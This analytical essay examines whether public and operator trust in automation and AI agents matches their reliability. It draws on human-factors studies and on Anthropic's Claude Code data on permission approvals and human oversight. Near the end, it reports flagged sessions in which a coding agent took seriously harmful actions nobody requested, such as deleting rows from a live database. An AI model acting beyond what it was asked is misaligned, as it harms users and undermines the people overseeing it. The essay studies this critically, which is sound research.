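# Whether public and operator trust in AI autonomy tracks actual reliability

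## What it means for trust to match reliability

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first studied trust in automation in autopilots and factory controllers. They now also study trust in AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. The main question is whether people give these systems as much autonomy as the systems' failure rates justify.

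Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, only 9% of Los Angeles County residents in a survey covered by MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) thought driverless cars were safe from crashes. Whether a developer who approves every request is too trusting, or a resident who refuses to ride in a driverless taxi is too wary, depends on how often the agent's commands do damage and how often the car crashes.

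There are four main views of how trust and failure rates relate. The first is that experience brings trust into line with reliability, because people who use a system see it succeed and fail. The second is that operators, the people who use or supervise a system directly, come to trust it too much, because they have little reason to keep checking a system that usually works. The third is that trust lags behind reliability as systems improve. The fourth is that public distrust is mainly about control over where and how AI is used, so lower error rates would do little to reduce it.

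### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's or institution's expectation that a system will do what is needed when they cannot fully check it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats it as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty, when they stand to lose something if the system fails. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who uses AI credit scores. The officer can be said to trust a score only if a wrong one would be costly and the officer knows it might be wrong. On this account, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

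Reliance is behavior, such as delegating a task, approving an action, or not checking a result. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, and that workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. A developer who approves every request may trust the agent or may just want the prompts to stop. An approval rate is therefore evidence about reliance, while a survey answer is evidence about trust, and either can change without the other.

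Research often blurs trust with reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that experimenters typically test for appropriate trust by counting how often users follow the system's advice. Self-reports can also be hard to interpret. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from how trustworthy, or how accurate, they thought it was.

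### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Reliability is how consistently a system performs a given task correctly and safely in real use. Capability is the hardest thing it can do on a good attempt, which is a poor guide to how often it fails. Lee and See compare trust with the automation's "capabilities". The distinction probably mattered little for the automation they had in mind, but it matters a great deal for current AI models, for which reliability is the better standard.

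Their framework has three measures of whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is how closely trust matches reliability. Too much trust is called overtrust, and too little is called undertrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system (functional specificity) or to particular moments and situations (temporal specificity).

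An example with invented numbers shows why calibration is not enough. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on task A and 60% on task B. One user trusts it 80% on both tasks, and a second, warier user trusts it 70% on A and 35% on B.

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's reliability | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Uniform user's trust | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wary user's trust | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |

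If the two tasks are equally common, the uniform user's trust is only 2.5 points too high on average, because undertrust of 15 points on A nearly cancels overtrust of 20 points on B. But this user's resolution is zero, since trust stays the same when reliability drops by 35 points from A to B.

The errors do not cancel in practice. If a user checks the system's work whenever trust falls below some threshold, having a single level of trust for both tasks means checking everything or nothing. Over 100 jobs of each kind, checking nothing lets 45 failures through, 40 of them on task B. Checking everything could catch all 45, but half the effort goes to task A, which has only five of the failures. A user whose trust followed reliability could check only task B and let five failures through.

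Whether the uniform user's trust matches the system's average reliability also depends on the mix of work. If task B grows to four-fifths of the jobs, the system's average falls to 67% and the same 80% trust is now 13 points too high, although neither the user nor the system has changed. This seems a realistic worry for AI agents, since people who are happy with an agent tend to give it harder tasks.

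The wary user has the opposite profile. Their trust is 25 points too low on both tasks, so it is poorly calibrated, but it falls by exactly as much as reliability does from one task to the other. As a result, they check too much overall but can tell which task needs checking more.

A user who has one level of trust for the whole system could also be described as lacking functional specificity. The measures overlap, and for most purposes resolution can describe how well trust distinguishes between tasks, systems or moments. People seem to vary in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little.

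### Misuse, disuse and the bases of trust

Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to misuse or disuse automation, terms the field took from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

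Operators are not always at fault. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean that designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people supervising it, and they argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse.

Lee and See sort the things people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A robotaxi passenger who has taken fifty uneventful rides is judging it by performance. A neighbour who has never taken one, and objects to what the company wants from the city's streets, is judging it by purpose.

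Reliability bears directly on only one basis of trust, performance, so someone can know a system's failure rate accurately and still not trust it. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See suggest that trust can be robust when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. They also suggest that trust based on an understanding of motives is more stable than trust based on a good record alone.

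### Matching by luck

A person's trust can match a system's reliability by accident. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to do what the person is counting on it to do. They imagine a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. This user will often be right, because well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well, because the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same.

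The definition comes with a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

One could test the uniform user above by cutting the system's reliability to 50% on both tasks and checking whether the user's 80% trust changes. If it does not, the near-match was luck. Warrant is thus closely related to resolution, since both depend on trust responding to reliability. A survey taken on a single date cannot establish warrant, even if it finds that trust and reliability match.

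Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. People can follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches good reasoning on the task, or they can judge its behaviour from test results, records of real use or the word of an expert. Evidence from behaviour is only as good as the evaluation behind it, so a good score justifies little trust if the test cases differ from the cases people will actually face.

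Benk and Sokol object to the whole idea of calibrating trust, because it presupposes that someone knows the right answer and that the standard for judging it stays fixed. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Whether the tool deserved trust on path length has little bearing on whether the decision was good.

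This seems right about open-ended decisions, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept the calibration framing for well-defined ones. Many of the failures that matter for autonomy are well defined, such as a car hitting someone or an agent deleting a database. It is much less clear whether a coding agent chose the best design for a program, and talk of calibrated trust in such cases can suggest a precision that nobody has.

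### Reliability as several quantities

A single percentage is too coarse a measure of reliability for AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to split reliability into four dimensions, and measures them with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1, while the second solves every task 80% of the time and scores 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The second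 agent's failures have no such pattern, so even an attentive user can do no better than trust it equally on every task.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Each metric is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance, such as a failing tool, reformatted data or a reworded instruction, divided by its ordinary accuracy. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. When it reports 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time, and it should be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

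The last dimension, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, covers how bad the failures are. They multiply the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. They keep the safety score out of the overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that commits the most severe violation in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 on safety.

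Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave better-calibrated confidence, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, yet many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. They acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, and a different software set-up around the models might change the results. Still, the findings are evidence against assuming that an agent's reliability improves as much as its capability.

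*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a similar gap in newer models on much easier material. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated run, the same five averaged 86%. They almost always found the right answer at least once, so the shortfall was in consistency.

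Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Each question also takes a single answer, while an agent's work takes many steps. If an agent got each step right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and never corrected, it would finish 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

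People rank the difficulty of tasks by human standards, which can lead them to trust a model too much or too little. After watching a model solve a hard mathematical problem, they will naturally expect it to be able to count mugs. If they had instead seen it miscount mugs, they might refuse its help with mathematics. Both inferences would be sensible about a person but may be wrong about the model.

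### Who does the trusting

Operators, the public and institutions learn about reliability in different ways. Operators can see a system's output, so they have direct evidence of how it performs on their own tasks. The public mostly hears about systems that other people use. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip can set a person's level of trust before any contact, and that people trust engineers they have never met because the profession is trained and regulated. The same person can belong to both groups, such as a developer who approves every command an AI agent runs and who, as a resident, avoids robotaxis.

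Institutions such as regulators, insurers and employers decide what others may or must use. They can count failures across thousands of users, which no single operator can do, and they can demand tests before a system goes into service. Many people who trust a system are trusting an institution that has vouched for it. That can be reasonable, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that the expert who evaluates a system may not be among those harmed if it fails.

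## The view that experience teaches people how much to trust

The first of the four views is that regular use is enough to make people's trust in a machine match its reliability. People who trust it too much become more careful after suffering from its mistakes, and people who trust it too little hand over more of the work after seeing it do well. They don't need to know its failure rate or understand how it works, as long as they keep using it and find out when it was wrong.

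If experience teaches people how much to trust a machine, their trust should fall when it starts to fail and rise again when it stops failing, and their reliance on it should change with their trust. Human-factors researchers first tested these predictions on a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### The pasteurisation plant

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a task in which the operator had to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. If the milk reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, a valve sends it to the output vat. Cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator adjusts the steam that heats the milk, and can either set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

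*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with this kind of plant, in which operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they distrusted it. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. In the previous section's terms, their trust had some functional specificity.

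Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) tracked how trust changed as faults came and went. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments from this research. Some faults were brief and others continued from trial to trial, and both kinds affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust fell to its lowest point when a continuing fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault was still there. The partial recovery makes sense if operators had learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

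These results fit the view well, but Muir and Moray also found that trust "changed very little with experience", with a few exceptions. Perhaps operators assessed the pumps quickly and had little left to learn, or perhaps their first impressions persisted.

Another of their findings has not been replicated. Muir and Moray reported that an operator's overall trust depended at first on faith that the machine would cope with situations the operator had not yet seen, later on the machine's dependability, and finally on how predictable its behaviour was. But when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also reported results that did not match the original, and its operators used automatic control more than the original ones had.

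The failed replication concerns the order in which trust develops. Jieun Lee still found that trust grew with use and that a period without errors could restore trust after a fault. However, faults had a fairly small effect on trust in the plant, which suggests that experience may teach people less about a machine's failures than the early experiments implied.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In John Lee's experiments, operators chose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in doing the job themselves. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

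Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a mathematical model. Preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence:

P = T − SC

An operator switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold and back to manual when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, they stay in their current mode. The threshold explains why operators in the plant experiments tended to spend an entire trial in one mode.

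In the model's simulations, the chance of using the automation was close to 1/(1 + e^(−5.13(P + 0.09))), where P is the operator's trust minus their self-confidence. An operator whose trust and self-confidence were equal would use the automation about 61% of the time. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, an operator whose trust was 0.3 higher than their self-confidence would use it 88% of the time, and one whose trust was 0.3 lower would use it 25% of the time. A modest change in either trust or self-confidence can therefore move an operator from using the automation most of the time to using it less than half the time.

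How much people rely on a machine also depends on their confidence in themselves, which complicates the idea that using a machine corrects people's trust in it. A skilled operator may rightly refuse to use a reliable machine because the operator is even more reliable. People who lose confidence in themselves can come to rely on a machine more, even if neither the machine nor their opinion of it has changed.

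The model also gives a more exact account of learning. In each period, trust moves part of the way from its old level towards the operator's current belief about how well the automation works:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief

The model also includes a random term, left out here. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, a value that Lee and Moray's data had supported. Suppose the automation's performance drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the operator sees this immediately. Trust falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. If an engineer then repairs the fault, trust climbs to about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.86. The operator trusts too much just after the fault begins and too little just after it ends, but each error halves every period. In its strongest form, the view holds that overtrust and undertrust are temporary lags, and that trust eventually matches the automation's performance.

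Operators cannot keep learning how much to trust automation if they stop getting information about it. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe even when they are not relying on it, such as a radar display, from automation that they can judge only by using it, such as the sorting function of a photocopier. In their simulations, operators abandoned both kinds after a fault. Once the fault was gone, they returned sooner to the kind they could still observe. Because they had stopped using the other kind, they could not learn that it was working again, and their distrust lasted.

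This was a simulation, so its results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people. Gao and Lee offer it as one possible reason why trust failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's plant but recovered quickly in some other experiments. If they are right, experience corrects too much trust better than too little, because people who trust a machine too little may stop using it and so stop seeing how well it works. Most AI agents are more like the photocopier than the radar in this respect.

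Better information seems to help people calibrate their trust. Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. Some heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. Those who heard the meaningful sound had better calibrated trust, and their trust adjusted faster when the automation failed. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across the four conditions, although Gao and Lee had chosen its settings partly to fit these data.

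### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

See's participants had about two and a half hours of trials. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. If experience calibrates trust, the effect should be visible among these users.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

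Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had not given up on supervision. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic reads the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each step can stop a bad action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action. This is plausible, particularly since Anthropic reported in August that users approve nearly all permission requests. If most of those approvals are a formality, users lose little by skipping them.

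It is harder to tell whether people delegate more because they have learned that the agent usually succeeds or because they have become complacent. The interruption rate is a little evidence against complacency, since someone who never looked at the agent's work would have no reason to interrupt it. But it measures how often people stepped in, not the share of the agent's mistakes they caught, which is more important. The averages could also hide two groups, one that watches closely and interrupts often and another that has stopped watching.

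The data on Anthropic's own staff have a similar problem. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is probably the study's best evidence for the view, because reliance rose along with measured success. But Anthropic treats both fewer interventions among staff and more interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both readings may be correct, since the two figures measure different things in different groups. Still, if either a rise or a fall can count as evidence of healthy supervision, neither is strong evidence alone.

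Self-selection also weakens the comparison between new and experienced users, since people who found the agent unreliable probably used it less or left. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 18 of the 20 and 27 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% (18 of 45), even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

These were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would separate learning from selection. Even then, as Anthropic acknowledges, some of the change might just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

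Anthropic's data on other agents built with its models give a different reason for doubt. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. If trust followed reliability, people should supervise harder tasks more closely, because failures are presumably more common there. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks. Both explanations are reasonable, and within Claude Code people interrupted more as tasks became more complex. But the first explanation is about convenience, so it gives no reason to think that the level of supervision is right.

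Coding is also a good setting for learning from experience because programmers can run the code and undo many mistakes. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined across its customers' agents appeared irreversible. Results from coding may not apply to medicine or finance, where errors can take much longer to discover.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that users still grant models too little autonomy. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, even experienced users have not yet learned to trust the models enough.

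Anthropic first notes that the length of turns at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already have done more than users asked of them.

The smooth rise in autonomy could have several causes. Trust in the pasteurisation plant also adjusted gradually, so a sudden improvement in reliability could still raise autonomy smoothly. Or users may have grown steadily more comfortable whether or not the models improved, in which case the trend would reveal little about how well trust tracks reliability. Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January,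 as the user base doubled and people returned from holiday.

The second argument compares the length of turns in Claude Code with findings from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes and the median turn about 45 seconds.

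Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a human would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent ran, and an agent may finish five hours of human work much faster. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences. Short turns don't necessarily indicate distrust either, because many of the tasks people have for a coding agent are small.

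A bigger problem is that succeeding half the time on five-hour tasks shows capability rather than reliability. As a rough illustration, if the chance of failure accumulated at a constant rate as tasks got longer, a model that succeeds half the time at five hours would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. Real failure rates may not follow this curve. Still, how much autonomy users should grant depends heavily on the success rate they need, and a user who won't hand over a five-hour task with a 50% chance of success isn't undertrusting the model.

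There could still be an overhang for tasks where failure does little harm. If a user can check a result in a minute and discard it if it's wrong, an agent that succeeds only 50% of the time may still be well worth using. To show that users were too cautious, one would need to compare the harm from the agent's failures with the value of the work users held back, task by task, which Anthropic's comparison does not do.

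Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells the product and uses these data to argue against rules requiring humans to approve every action. It discloses many of the study's limits, including that the data come from one provider and that Claude classified the sessions. Independent researchers would need similar records from other companies to check whether the pattern is general.

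### When reliance outgrows the ability to check

Coding is not the only place where use has grown quickly. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of participants to 96%. The answers about difficult problems show how reliance changed alongside people's confidence in their own abilities:

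| | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (36 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI on difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Think they could solve them alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Think they could check a solution | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

By the last wave, more people used AI on difficult problems and fewer thought they could check the results. Between the second and third waves, reliance rose by 21 points and confidence in solving the problems alone fell by 13, while the reliability rating hardly changed. In light of the plant experiments, this is what one would expect if reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence and self-confidence is what changed. Reliance could then grow without people learning anything new about the machine.

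Participants also tried four mathematical problems. In the last wave, 48% of answers to the hardest one, maximising a profit under constraints, were correct. The share of participants who believed their answer was right was more than 30 percentage points higher, but only those who had used ChatGPT rated their answers, so the two figures may cover different people.

The study is too small to be strong evidence. AI use on difficult problems rose from 11 of 21 people to 17 of 23, but the group's membership changed between waves, which may explain some of the rise. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group. They asked people whether they could check a solution but did not test whether they could. Lower confidence might be a sign of learning, if people had discovered that AI answers were harder to check than they first thought. But if experience calibrates trust,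 that discovery should have made them more careful about using AI on difficult problems, and they used it more.

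## The view that operators come to trust automation too much

People who hold the second view agree that operators learn from using a system. They think that what operators mostly learn is to stop checking it. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reliable system rarely fails, so the person supervising it rarely catches anything by checking.
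2. Checking takes time and attention that the person could spend on something else.
3. The longer the system works, the less the person checks.
4. When the system finally fails, the supervisor isn't watching and may no longer be able to take over.

Human-factors researchers call the decline in checking "automation complacency". A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to check less is when automation is reliable. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 requests a day and a proper check of each takes 15 seconds. If one request in 20 is bad, a developer who checks them all finds two or three bad ones a day, or about one for every five minutes of checking. If one in 1,000 is bad, the developer finds about one every four working weeks, after more than four hours of checking.

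Bainbridge did not think effort or motivation could solve this. She cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy down readings without taking them in.

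The operator's ability to take over also declines. Manual skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Emergencies call for more skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong with the process.

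Even an alert and practised operator may not be able to judge the system's decisions. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working properly. If the computer takes more factors into account than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

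Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum". As designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They then become less able to take manual control when needed.

Greater reliability can still improve safety overall, despite the conundrum. Suppose a system fails on 50 tasks in every 1,000 and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so five get through. If engineers halve the failures to 25 but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 70%, seven or eight get through, which is more than before. But if engineers cut the failures to one in 1,000, at most one gets through, even if the supervisor never looks. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when a system is reliable enough for people to relax but still fails often enough that they need to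 catch its failures.

Operators do not always come to trust automation too much. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was there. She linked this to pride in skill and to the boredom of a job that carries responsibility but offers no way to stay good at it.

### Complacency in the flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

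For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation kept changing.

Both groups had the same tracking and fuel tasks, so workload alone cannot explain this difference, and the automation's past behaviour must have mattered too. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so complacency may not require a good record. Perhaps people stop paying attention to anything that behaves the same way for long enough.

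But when watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and similarly concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. They also reported that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

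Complacency among experts counts against the view that experience calibrates trust, because experts have had the most experience. It is also directly relevant to AI agents, because complacency appears when people are occupied with other tasks, and people usually delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime.

### The emergency robot and the *Royal Majesty*

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would rely on a robot they had just seen fail. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. In some cases it first led the volunteer into the wrong room and circled twice. In others it stopped moving,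 and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the signposted door they had come in by. All of them followed it, however badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only in versions of the experiment where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

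This looks like overtrust, but it isn't complacency, since the robot had no long record of success to make people relax. The researchers suggested that people under time pressure treated it as an authority figure. In earlier simulation studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so calm experiments may poorly predict what people do in a crisis.

Following the robot may also not have been a mistake. Georgia Tech notes that people leaving a building sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, and an emergency robot could correct that habit. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. In a later experiment, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), about 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit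 after a smoke alarm. This confirms that people tend to comply, but compliance is overtrust only if they had good reason to doubt the robot.

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as an example of misuse, fits Bainbridge's argument better. The cruise ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB attributed the accident partly to the officers' overreliance on the ship's automated bridge features and partly to failings by the company.

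The *Royal Majesty* grounding is good evidence that overreliance can cause a serious accident, but it doesn't show how common overreliance is or how often it leads to an accident. Accident investigations cover only failures, so they leave out other crews who may have relied on their instruments just as heavily and reached port safely.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Permission requests from coding agents make it possible to count how often people miss a failure. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, but that rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97% of requests were safe, approving exactly those would be perfect supervision.

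Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A careful developer who refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does a careless one who refuses 30 at random and stops about one of the bad requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer with the same approval rate would refuse at least 29 harmless ones.

The approval rate depends on both how often the agent asks to do something dangerous and how often the developer notices. Judging whether people trust a system too much requires the detection rate, the share of the system's failures that the person relying on it notices. This rate is 100% for the careful developer and about 3% for the careless one.

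For its August 2026 article, Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. If ordinary users do no better, manual approval stops about one dangerous command in seven.

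The commands do not seem to have been especially hard to recognise. An automated check blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission requests, most of which are presumably safe. The comparison is loose because the two groups were doing different work, but it suggests that by late in a session the testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones. Their reliance therefore had very low resolution, as defined earlier.

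Fatigue or habit would explain the decline, but differences between testers might also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will probably reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

### Were the testers trusting too much?

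The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. By Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust, approving a command that cannot hurt you involves no trust. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but they did not know that the evaluation was about permission prompts. They may have treated the prompts as a distraction from the coding.

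Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

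So manual approval lets serious harm through in real work. But these sessions were flagged, so the percentages don't represent ordinary use, and an AI model graded how harmful each session was. People who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work. The figures also leave out how many harmful actions those users stopped, so they can't replace the experiment's detection rate.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support making its automated check the default, and a low score for human reviewers helps that case. Simon Willison, an independent developer who commented on the article, wanted more outside confirmation of the company's claims about resistance to attacks, but he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them behave safely. An outside group could address most of these objections by repeating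 the experiment with developers working in their own repositories.

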